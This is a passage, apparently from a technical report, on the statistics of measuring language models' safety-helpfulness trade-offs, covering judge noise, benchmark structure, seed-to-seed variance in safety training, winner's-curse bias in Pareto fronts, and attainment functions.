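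*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to certification, which tests whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. It makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge, which limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model. In its example, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method was less likely to certify a safe model than a test using the judge's exact error rates.

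It is sometimes better to use human labels alone than to add a judge model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, using human labels to correct the judge's scores gave estimates no more precise than using the same labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected scores to be more precise.

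Messing measured how much the choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. Three judges rated 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges, including disagreements over particular answers and prompt wordings, made up 73% of the variance in the average score. In this application and a second one, which rated political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so accurate intervals would be roughly two to three times as wide. These wider intervals allow for untried judges, so they are too cautious for a developer who cares only about one fixed panel.

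In Kaplan's results, by contrast, the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 answers again. But Kaplan kept one judge and compared versions of the same model, so any constant bias cancelled, whereas Messing changed the judge. Repeatable scores can still be unreliable, as *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* shows. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) set Gemini-3-Flash to a temperature of zero, and it gave identical scores to identical travel plans, but its scores changed when they reworded a plan without changing its content.

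On a safety-capability plot, therefore, one well-checked judge may be enough to rank similar models, but estimating the position of the whole front requires several judges or human labels.

### Does a harmlessness score measure one thing?

So far, s has been the average over "harmful prompts of that kind". If the test contains several kinds, the score depends on how many of each it has.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help measure how noisy a model's position is. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability that a model with ability *θ* passes is an S-shaped function of *a*(*θ* − *b*). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, applied this method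 to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain how the abilities varied together across 134 of the models.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers call these factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness was only 0.01. A single safety average would therefore hide about half of the differences between models.

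Averaging all eight benchmarks into one harmlessness score would also mix the two axes of the plot. One of them, OR-Bench-Hard, rewards models for answering innocent requests that look harmful. Models' abilities on it had correlations of between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on two benchmarks of harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard belongs on the helpfulness axis, because averaging it with those benchmarks lets gains on one kind offset losses on the other and hides part of the trade-off that the plot should show.

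The third factor is less convincing. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching answers for set phrases. The factor could reflect this scoring method instead of a kind of harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot clearly tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

Even a single benchmark can measure more than one ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four refusal datasets in HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every prompt, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the results barely distinguished the models. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, had enough variation to analyse. There, a statistical model with one underlying ability predicted held-out results clearly worse than one with separate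 abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. Copyright prompts made up about a quarter of the test and were by far the least stable category in Larsen's data.

The mix of harmful prompts can change which models are on the front. Suppose 100 of the 400 harmful prompts ask for copyrighted text. B handles 90% of the other prompts safely but only 50% of the copyright ones, which gives its overall score of 0.80. C handles 86% and 58% safely, which gives 0.79. If copyright prompts made up more than a third of the test instead of a quarter, C would score higher than B on harmlessness and move onto the front. Standard errors don't capture this effect, because it comes from a decision about what counts as harm.

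## How much does the Pareto front move when the same training is repeated?

The error bars so far describe B itself, the one set of weights that its developer saved. A developer deciding whether to use B's training recipe again needs something else, namely the average score of all the models that the recipe could produce. B is one draw from that group:

measured score = recipe average + run effect + evaluation error

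The run effect is the difference between this run's true score and the recipe's average. Adding prompts reduces the evaluation error but not the run effect, so an interval can be correct for B's true score but useless for estimating the recipe's average.

### A study of 150 small models

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and in post-training it learns to answer requests and refuse some of them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the run effects of both stages.

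They started from 75 models with 1 billion parameters from a project called DataDecide, which had pretrained three seeds on each of 25 data recipes (collections of pretraining text). They then gave every model the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times. A judge model labelled the answers, and Chang and colleagues corrected the resulting non-refusal rates using a sample of human labels. They split the variance of the models' average rates into three parts:

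| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 points |

Within one recipe, only the factors in the last two rows vary. Pretraining accounts for 32 of their combined 51 percentage points, so a team that pretrains once and repeats only the post-training misses about five eighths of the run-to-run variance.

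Pretraining's share of the variance within a recipe is steadier than the wide intervals suggest. It stayed between 63% and 65% under all four ways of labelling the answers, while the data recipe's share fell from 51% to 23% when Chang and colleagues switched judges. Still, the 95% interval for the difference between the two variances just includes zero, so an even split is possible.

The data recipe's 49% share depends on which recipes the study compared, and those differed only in pretraining text. When Chang and colleagues kept one data recipe and changed the safety examples instead, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%. If the study had also varied the safety training, the recipe's share would probably have been much larger.

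A single model's score estimated the average for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.4 points. Randomness in the sampled answers contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, so asking each prompt another 20 times would barely have reduced the error. Averaging two pretraining runs, each with one post-training seed, reduced the standard error to 2.4 points, and averaging three reduced it to 2.0. Averaging four post-training seeds from one pretraining run reduced it only to 2.9.

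Errors of this size can change which data recipe appears better. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each, then checked the order against the averages of all six models per recipe. The single models gave the opposite order 23% of the time, and 15% of the time when the averages were at least two points apart.

Training runs with the same random seed can still produce models that behave differently. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more with its original seed. The copies' agreement with the original on which prompts to refuse was only slightly higher than that of models with different seeds. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the results, and these differences grow over a long training run.

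### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Few teams can afford to repeat pretraining, so most replications start from an already pretrained model. This design is right if the recipe is to fine-tune that particular model, since nobody will pretrain it again.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on two collections of ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination. They tested the fine-tuned models on 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfilled, or one minus harmlessness. In the most extreme case, a Llama model after four passes through its data, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

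If the scores are roughly normal, a range of 0.09 among five values suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Answer sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.02, and subtracting its variance would leave a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.03. This is probably too high for a typical case, because Fraser and colleagues singled out the widest range.

Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in every case, so the main finding was consistent despite the variation. A smaller finding, that Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, was less reliable. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a team with a single seed might have concluded the opposite.

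Fraser and colleagues didn't test innocent prompts, so their results can't show whether the more harmful seeds were also more helpful. Two replications from 2026 report both harmful compliance and over-refusal, the share of innocent prompts that a model refuses.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row. They also trained some versions on 500 safety examples, either to copy supplied safe answers or to stay close to the original model's token probabilities. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, converted into this report's two scores. Helpfulness here is the share of 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous that the model did not refuse, and harmlessness is the share of 240 harmful prompts that it handled safely.

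| Model and training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, tasks only | 94.1% ± 1.3 | 24.7% ± 1.3 |
| Mistral, copying safe answers | 32.3% ± 3.8 | 98.9% ± 1.0 |
| Mistral, staying close to the original | 81.5% ± 2.0 | 54.6% ± 1.8 |
| Llama, copying safe answers | 16.2% ± 4.7 | 98.5% ± 0.6 |
| Llama, staying close to the original | 27.5% ± 4.6 | 95.8% ± 2.2 |

The Mistral methods differ so much that the seed hardly affects how they compare. The seed matters more for the two Llama methods, because their 2.7-point gap in harmlessness is not much larger than the standard deviations.

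Three seeds are also too few to measure a spread well. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 4.6 points from three seeds is compatible with a true value from about 2.4 to 29.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (*Safety for Whom?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation and compared two seeds for each of three recipes. Across 12 passes through the data, the two seeds' rates of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 points, while their over-refusal rates differed by up to 8.0. Over-refusal varied more partly because it was measured on only 250 innocent prompts, compared with 2,915 harmful prompts for the unsafe rate.

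Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that helpfulness is less stable than safety. When one model's score is used to estimate the average for its data recipe, the standard error is 4.5 points on innocent prompts and 3.4 on harmful ones. The pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance on innocent prompts. But all these tests measure helpfulness with innocent prompts that look suspicious. Scores would probably vary less on everyday requests, which models rarely refuse.

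### More runs or more prompts?

Suppose the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.03 and the evaluation error for one model on 400 prompts is 0.02. If the two are independent, their variances add, and the total error for one run is √(0.03² + 0.02²), or 0.036. Using four times as many prompts halves the evaluation error but reduces the total only to 0.032. Averaging three runs, each tested on 400 new prompts, divides the whole variance by three and reduces the total error to 0.021.

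However, developers usually test every run on the same prompts. If those 400 prompts happen to be unusually hard, they are hard for all three runs, and averaging the runs doesn't remove that error.

The correction depends on how similarly the runs respond to each prompt. In the earlier example for B, the variance of a single graded answer was 0.16, of which 0.11 came from differences between prompts and 0.05 from differences between answers. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the per-prompt non-refusal rates of two pretraining runs on the same data. With that correlation, the squared error for three runs is:

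[0.03² + 0.05/400 + (0.11/400) × (1 + 2 × 0.81)] / 3

This gives an error of 0.024 instead of 0.021. Adding more runs on the same 400 prompts would never reduce it below about 0.015.

| Design | Error in the recipe's average |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 400 prompts | 0.036 |
| 1 run, 1,600 prompts | 0.032 |
| 1 run, unlimited prompts | 0.030 |
| 3 runs, the same 400 prompts | 0.024 |
| 3 runs, 400 new prompts each | 0.021 |
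| 3 post-trainings of one pretrained model, 400 new prompts each | 0.028 |

The last row assumes that pretraining causes five eighths of the run-to-run variance. Its design is the most misleading because the spread between the three scores would suggest an error of about 0.016, which leaves out the effect of the pretraining that all three models share.

Sharing prompts is better for comparing two recipes because much of the common prompt error cancels. Suppose each recipe has three runs, and the correlation between runs of different recipes is 0.78, as in Chang and colleagues' study. The error of the gap is then about 0.027 on shared prompts and 0.029 on separate ones. Both errors are too large to distinguish recipes as close as B and C. To detect a true gap of 0.02 four times out of five, a developer would need about 50 runs of each recipe, with 400 new prompts per run.

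The best balance also depends on cost. If each run has its own prompts, the number of prompts per run that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is:

(standard deviation of one graded answer / run-to-run standard deviation) × √(cost of a run / cost of a prompt)

For B, the first ratio is 0.4/0.03, or about 13. If a run costs as much as grading 10,000 answers, the formula gives about 1,300 prompts per run. Any money left is better spent on more runs.

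When a test is very small, adding prompts can reduce the error more than repeating the training. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compared defences against harmful fine-tuning using ten prompts and one run per configuration, without a fixed seed. One defence gave the least harmful content and another kept the highest refusal rate, at 50%. For five refusals out of ten prompts, the exact 95% interval is 19% to 81%. If the run-to-run standard deviation were 0.03, going from ten prompts to 400 would cut the total standard error from 0.16 to 0.04, while adding two more runs on ten new prompts each would cut it only to 0.09. Akram and colleagues describe the trade-off as an observed pattern, not a statistically resolved effect.

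### Along the front or across it

A new seed can change both scores without changing the trade-off between them. Suppose a model rates each prompt's apparent danger and refuses when the rating passes a threshold. If a new seed lowers the threshold, the model refuses more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and so moves along the front. A seed that changes how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones moves it to a better or worse trade-off.

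Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, turns this into a calculation. Assume that perceived danger follows a normal distribution for each kind of prompt, with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then:

separation = z(helpfulness) + z(harmlessness)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so z(0.84) is 0.99. The separation is 1.81 for A, 1.84 for B and 1.82 for D, so these three could be almost the same model with different thresholds. It is 1.72 for C and 1.66 for E. The calculation treats every failure as a wrong decision about refusing, so it doesn't cover answers that are simply bad.

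Chang and colleagues observed something close to a pure threshold shift. They repeated the last stage of post-training on another 1B model, changing only the order of the examples. Both new seeds gave lower refusal rates than the original on all seven sources of prompts. With one of them, refusals fell from 37.3% to 29.7% on a set of innocent prompts and from 55.6% to 49.9% on a set of harmful ones.

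Their pretraining runs behaved differently. For one data recipe, they post-trained each of three pretraining runs with four seeds. The averages below use the judge's uncorrected labels, which overstate compliance with disguised harmful requests.

| Pretraining run | Helpfulness on suspicious-looking innocent prompts | Harmlessness on disguised requests | Harmlessness on plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
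| 1 | 0.605 | 0.516 | 0.764 |
| 2 | 0.718 | 0.512 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.679 | 0.506 | 0.729 |

On disguised requests, run 2 is 11 points more helpful than run 1 and almost exactly as safe, which is a move across the front. On plain requests it is also five points less safe, which looks more like a move along the front. All twelve models came from the same recipe. If we plot them as though they came from twelve different methods, the front for disguised requests contains five models, none of them from run 1, and the front for plain requests contains nine, including all four from run 1.

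For someone comparing methods, a threshold shift is less worrying than a worse trade-off, because a developer can often reverse the shift by adjusting the safety data but can't fix a worse trade-off that way. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of innocent prompts among their 500 safety examples from 30% to 50%, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points in the two Mistral sequences they tested, while harmful compliance rose by one to six.

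A developer can tell the two kinds of movement apart by recording both scores for every seed and calculating their correlation, which separate error bars don't show. A strong negative correlation means that changing the seed mostly moved the models along the front, so the front itself may be much more certain than the individual scores.

### Do small models predict large ones?

Chang and colleagues repeated part of their study with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters. At every size, two runs on the same data differed in which prompts they refused. Average non-refusal rates spanned 6 points among twelve models at 150 million parameters, 14 points at 300 million and 6 points at 1 billion, so there is no sign that the range steadily shrinks as models get larger. However, three sizes provide limited evidence, and the smallest models complied so often that their scores could not vary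 much.

The replications by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado and by López-Ávila and colleagues used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and changing the seed still shifted scores by several points. But they repeated only fine-tuning. Pretraining several models of that size takes a lot of compute. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7B models that differed in their initial weights, and Chang and colleagues estimate that each took about 15,000 GPU-hours.

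Larger models might vary less if they learn to distinguish harmful from innocent requests more clearly. But leading developers also use long stages of reinforcement learning, which Chang and colleagues left out and which could add variation. For example, the REINFORCE runs by Lu and colleagues converged at very different speeds with identical settings.

A developer with one large pretrained model can at least repeat its post-training several times and measure the standard deviation across those runs, after subtracting evaluation noise. If pretraining causes five eighths of the variance at that scale too, the full run-to-run standard deviation is about 1.6 times as large. A post-training standard deviation of 0.02 would become about 0.033. The factor of 1.6 comes entirely from models with 1 billion parameters, so it is better used as a rough guess than as a correction.

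## Why does a measured Pareto front look better than the true one?

The choice of prompts, the judge and the random seed make some models score better than they should and others worse. These errors make the front look better than it is on average, because drawing a front means picking the models that measured best, and some of those measured well by luck.

### The winner's curse in a single score

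Suppose three models are equally safe, and each harmlessness score has an independent, normally distributed error. Each score is right on average, but the highest is on average 0.85 standard errors too high. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes this example from a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. The effect is better known as the winner's curse, after auctions where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win.

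The best measured score tends to exceed that model's true score by more when there are more candidates. The expected excess is 1.03 standard errors with four equal candidates, 1.54 with ten and 1.77 with sixteen, so a developer who tests many checkpoints and reports the best one should expect the reported score to be too high. Real differences between candidates reduce the excess, because a clearly better model can win without luck. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results from the original paper, and the corrected results show the same pattern.

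### Ten identical models

If ten models all have true scores of (0.80, 0.80), the true front is a single point. When a developer tests each model on 400 ordinary and 400 harmful prompts, every score has a standard error of 0.02. The best measured score on each axis will then average about 0.831, which is 0.031 (1.54 × 0.02) too high.

The measured front will also usually have several models on it. To count them, sort the models from most to least helpful. The first is always on the front. The second is on it only if it measured safer than the first, which has a probability of 1/2. The third has to beat both of the models above it on harmlessness, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on. If the errors on the two axes are independent, the expected number is:

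1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 = 2.93

This sum is the tenth harmonic number. *On the probability of a Pareto record* (Fill and Sun, 2024) gives the general result, which holds for any continuous distribution of errors as long as the two axes are independent. There is a 10% chance that a single model comes top on both axes, and a 62% chance that the front has three or more points.

These points always slope downwards because, of any two models on the front with different scores, the more helpful one must be less harmless, or it would dominate the other. On average, the most helpful model on the plot scores about (0.83, 0.80) and the safest about (0.80, 0.83). Gaining three points of harmlessness therefore appears to require giving up three points of helpfulness, even though there is no trade-off.

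A front's downward slope is therefore no evidence that safety and capability conflict. Better evidence would be that the same models stay in the same positions on the front when the developer tests them on new prompts.

Noise also makes the front look bigger. With the reference point at (0.5, 0.5), the true hypervolume is 0.090, but the measured one averages 0.109, about a fifth too large. On average, the models on the measured front score about 1.3 points too high on each axis, and the models left off it score about half a point too low.

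This outward bias comes from models that are close together. If the models are so far apart that noise can't change their order on either axis, and all the errors are independent, the measured hypervolume is right on average. In the table of models A to E, only B and C are very close, so the curse has much less effect there than among ten identical models.

### Correlated errors

When one judge scores every answer on both axes, the errors are usually negatively correlated, which puts more models on the front. For two identical models with normally distributed errors and a correlation of r, the chance that both appear on it is:

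1/2 − arcsin(r)/π

The chance is 1/2 with independent errors, 2/3 with a correlation of −0.5 and 1/3 with a correlation of +0.5. Fill and Sun show that, with enough negative dependence, every one of the ten models can be on the front, and that with enough positive dependence only one is. (They define dependence in their own way, which is not the same as ordinary correlation.)

Differences between seeds can have the same effect. Chang and colleagues trained twelve models from a single recipe, and nine were on the front for plain harmful requests. If the models had varied independently on the two axes, we would expect only about 3.1 on the front, so nine fits the earlier explanation that these runs mostly moved along the front.

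If a judge likes some models' writing style and marks them up on both scores, the errors in the two scores are positively correlated. The front then has fewer points, but the best measured score on each axis is still about 0.831 on average. With perfect correlation, one model gets the best score on both axes and appears to avoid the trade-off entirely.

Errors that all ten models share, such as those from unusually hard prompts, inflate the measured front less because they give no model an advantage. If half of each score's variance is shared, the expected excess on each axis falls from 0.031 to 0.022. The expected number of models on the front is still 2.93, because it depends only on how the models rank.

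### Measuring the same options again

Engineers have seen this happen to whole fronts. In *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Klikovits and Arcaini (2021) added noise to a standard test problem and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best solutions found so far. The front it reported lay well beyond the true one. When they averaged repeated measurements of the chosen solutions, the points moved back by more than one standard deviation of the noise on average, and some turned out to be dominated. The solutions' true scores were still close to the true front, so the search had mainly exaggerated how good they were.

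A laboratory experiment went worse. In *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, Shir, Roslund and colleagues (2011) shaped laser pulses with 80 adjustable settings, looking for low-intensity pulses that produced as many ions as possible from nitromethane gas. Their algorithm kept the best pulses along with their original measurements, and the resulting front was clearly better than that of unshaped pulses.

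They then fired the stored pulses again, and the average results were much worse and no longer better overall than those of the unshaped pulses. The most attractive compromise on the front had been an outlier, and it had displaced other pulses from that part of the front. Repeated searches with a different method had found good pulses in the same region, so the compromise was probably attainable, though not with the stored pulse.

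In a second, more stable experiment, the researchers remeasured the stored pulses every ten rounds. The front sometimes shrank sharply when they did, but they could reproduce the final front, which had a hypervolume 24.5% larger than that of the unshaped pulses. An algorithm called SMS-EMOA also gave a reproducible front without the remeasuring, but it improved the hypervolume by only 3%.

The noise in these experiments was mainly in the laser settings, not in the measurement of the results. The laser's pulse differed slightly from the one the algorithm had specified. This resembles run-to-run variance more than evaluation noise, because the settings are like a training recipe and each firing is like a new seed.

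The researchers' simulations show that a measured front can overstate how good its solutions are and still fall short of the true front. In one optical problem with 80 settings and the strongest noise, their algorithm reported an average hypervolume of 0.226, which fell to 0.195 when the solutions were re-evaluated without noise. The true front's hypervolume was 0.475, more than twice the reported value.

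### How large is the overstatement when models differ?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small test. Their formula for the overstatement makes these assumptions:

- The candidates' true gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
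- Each measured gain is the true gain, plus an error shared by all candidates, plus the candidate's own error, which has standard deviation e. Both errors are normal and average zero.
- The true gains and all the errors are independent of each other.
- The test questions are new, so no earlier choice depended on them.

The gain of the best-measured candidate is then too high by an average of:

(1 − h) × √(s² + e²) × κ, where h = s²/(s² + e²)

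Here κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, such as 1.54 for ten. The quantity h is the share of the variance between candidates' measured gains that reflects real differences. The same algebra works for scores. These are the results for ten models with an error of 0.02:

| Standard deviation of true scores | h | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.031 |
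| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.011 |

Hu and Tang tested the idea on Qwen models that classified questions, sorted banking queries or solved maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions. Hu and Tang compared the test scores with accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. For changes accepted in the first round, they used a version of the formula that accounts for the acceptance rule. With 16 test questions, they predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points and observed 9.1. With 64, they predicted 3.8 and observed 3.2. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points, so the formula is better for estimating the rough size of the overstatement than for correcting a single result.

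It also no longer applies once a system has used the same questions for several rounds. By the end, scores on the selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, its scores on 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

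### Fresh prompts and split prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose the models on one set of prompts and report their scores on another. The errors on the new prompts are independent of the selection, so each new score is right on average if the judge is unbiased. In the ten-model example, testing three chosen models on 400 new prompts of each kind means grading 2,400 answers in addition to the original 8,000.

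The developer must not then draw a new front. If the three models are identical, on average 1.83 of them will be on the new front, and the best score on each axis will again be too high, now by 0.017. *Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) warns against dropping models that new data show to be dominated. A user who relied on the first results might have chosen one of those models.

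They suggest drawing two fronts on the new data, an optimistic one through the best of the chosen models and a pessimistic one through the worst. They did this for a random forest, a standard prediction method, after a random search over its settings. Going from 200 to 500 tries raised the hypervolume on the selection data from 0.643 to 0.656. On new data, the optimistic hypervolume rose from 0.627 to 0.638, but the pessimistic one fell from 0.606 to 0.572. More searching therefore made the worst choices worse, even though the front improved on the selection data.

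Scoring on a small set of new questions removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, and detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

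Retesting on new prompts also doesn't remove luck in training. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good recipes, training each one once. If the standard deviation is 0.03 between runs and 0.02 for evaluation error, the best score will overstate its recipe's average by about 0.055. Retesting the saved model on new prompts removes only 0.017 of this, because the other 0.038 is a real advantage of that particular run. To remove the rest, the developer would have to train the recipe again with a new seed.

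If no new prompts are available, the developer can split the existing 400 in half, choosing models on one half and scoring them on the other. Using 200 prompts instead of 400 raises the standard error of each model's score from 0.020 to 0.028. If one model is truly two points safer than another, it also raises the chance of picking the wrong one from 24% to 31%.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the two estimates. But the selected model may differ between the halves, and then the average is not an estimate of either model's score. The same problem arises with a front, where the two halves may yield different sets of models.

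### Shrinkage and wider intervals

Shrinkage uses all the data and needs no new prompts. Each score moves towards the group average:

new estimate = α × score + (1 − α) × group average

The weight α is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. The developer estimates the variance of the true scores by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the measured scores. With ten identical models, this estimate will usually be close to zero, so the scores move close to (0.80, 0.80). For models A to E, α is at least 0.93 on both axes and every score moves by less than one point, so most of the spread between them is probably real.

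However, shrinkage can pull an exceptional model's score down too far, and the estimate of α is unreliable with only a few models. In runs with 16 test questions, Hu and Tang found that shrinking the gains largely removed the average overstatement but still left errors of between −8.5 and +5.8 points in individual settings. Shrinkage also doesn't change which models are on the front if every score on an axis has the same α above zero, because the order of the models stays the same.

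Another option is to leave the score alone and widen its interval. For the best of ten identical models, the ordinary 95% interval contains the true score only 78% of the time. Intervals wide enough to cover all twenty scores on both axes at once would extend 0.060 either side of each score instead of 0.039. They remain valid whichever models the developer picks.

Conditional intervals instead give the range of true scores that are plausible given that this model won. They can be narrower after a clear win but infinitely wide after a close one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections, including a hybrid that uses the all-at-once interval to limit the width of the conditional one. In the paper's main simulations, the hybrid was stable but wider than necessary. With small samples of pass-or-fail results, however, both the hybrid and the sample-splitting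 intervals contained the true score too rarely. No correction was best in every setting, and the uncorrected score often did best when the options differed greatly.

### Accurate scores for the wrong models

Suppose one model truly handles 82% of harmful prompts safely and another handles 80%, but the second measures 83.5%, so the developer chooses it. Its score is 3.5 points above its own true rate and 1.5 points above the better model's true rate. Berman and colleagues point out that the difference between these two errors always equals the regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option, which is 2 points here. Retesting the chosen model on new prompts will lower its score to about 80%, but the developer will still have the less safe model.

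This mistake can be invisible on a front. C was off the plotted front even though it had roughly even odds of belonging there. If the developer buys new prompts only for A, B, D and E, their new scores will be unbiased, but C will stay excluded. It would be better to retest C as well, because selection errors are most likely among near-misses. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) notes that a user making the final choice from noisy scores may also prefer a dominated option to the one that dominates it.

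A confirmation step doesn't necessarily lead to better choices. Hu and Tang chose a rewrite using half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, this method finished 1.6 points below accepting the best rewrite without confirmation, but the difference could be due to chance. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, point out more generally that correcting the evaluation of a chosen option can't produce a better option.

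All these remedies also assume that the measurements are right on average. The same three researchers questioned this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026). They simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no method could beat random placement, yet a common way of evaluating placements still reported employment gains of about 60%. They also constructed examples where sample splitting fails because the model used for evaluation is biased. A judge that passes polite but harmful answers could cause the same problem on a safety plot. Models that write such answers would be more likely to reach the front, and retesting them on new prompts with the same judge would not remove them.

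## How can a whole Pareto front be given an uncertainty band?

A developer can see how much a whole front varies by repeating everything that goes into producing one front, called the training effort, and comparing the resulting fronts. In the simplest case, an effort is one training run and its front consists of the run's best checkpoints.

Take three invented runs of the same recipe, each with two checkpoints on its front:

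| Run | More helpful checkpoint | Safer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.88, 0.72) | (0.76, 0.86) |
| 2 | (0.85, 0.78) | (0.72, 0.90) |
| 3 | (0.90, 0.66) | (0.78, 0.80) |

The three fronts cross, since run 3 has the most helpful checkpoint and run 2 has the safest. The obvious plot overlays all three fronts. That works for three runs but is hard to read with twenty, and *HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of language-model architectures, argues that overlaying fronts is not enough to show how they tend to vary.

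Averaging the scores is worse. If one run produces a single model scoring (0.90, 0.60) and another produces one scoring (0.60, 0.90), the average is (0.75, 0.75), but neither run has a model that scores at least 0.75 on both.

### The attainment function

Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001), in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function*, faced this problem with optimisation algorithms that return a different front on every run. Instead of averaging points, they fixed a pair of targets and looked at how often a run meets them. For a helpfulness target h and a harmlessness target s, the attainment function is:

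α(h, s) = probability that a run yields at least one model scoring at least h and at least s

The natural estimate is the share of runs that meet the targets. With targets of (0.75, 0.80), runs 1 and 3 both succeed with their safer checkpoints. Run 2 fails because one of its checkpoints is two points short on harmlessness and the other is three points short on helpfulness. The estimate is therefore 2/3.

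If every run produced only one model, the attainment function would be an ordinary multivariate distribution function, except that it would count scores above the targets instead of below them. The axes don't both have to be scores. *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms* (López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) puts solution quality on one axis and running time on the other. A developer could similarly plot harmlessness against training steps.

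To draw the estimate, we join up the hardest targets that a given number of runs meet. At each level of helpfulness, we list the best harmlessness that each run offers and take the second highest:

| Helpfulness target up to | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
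| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 0.88 | 0.72 | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | None | None | 0.66 | None |

The last column gives the surface that at least two of the three runs attain, with corners at (0.88, 0.66), (0.85, 0.72), (0.78, 0.78), (0.76, 0.80) and (0.72, 0.86). Each corner takes its helpfulness from one run and its harmlessness from another, so the surface describes what the recipe tends to achieve, but its corners are not actual models that could be released.

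Taking the highest value in each row instead gives the surface that at least one run attains. This is the front of all six checkpoints pooled, which a developer plots by keeping the best models from every seed. Adding runs can only move this front outwards, so a pooled front from twenty seeds will look better than one from three even if the recipe is the same. Taking the lowest value in each row gives the surface that all three runs attain.

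### Choosing an average front

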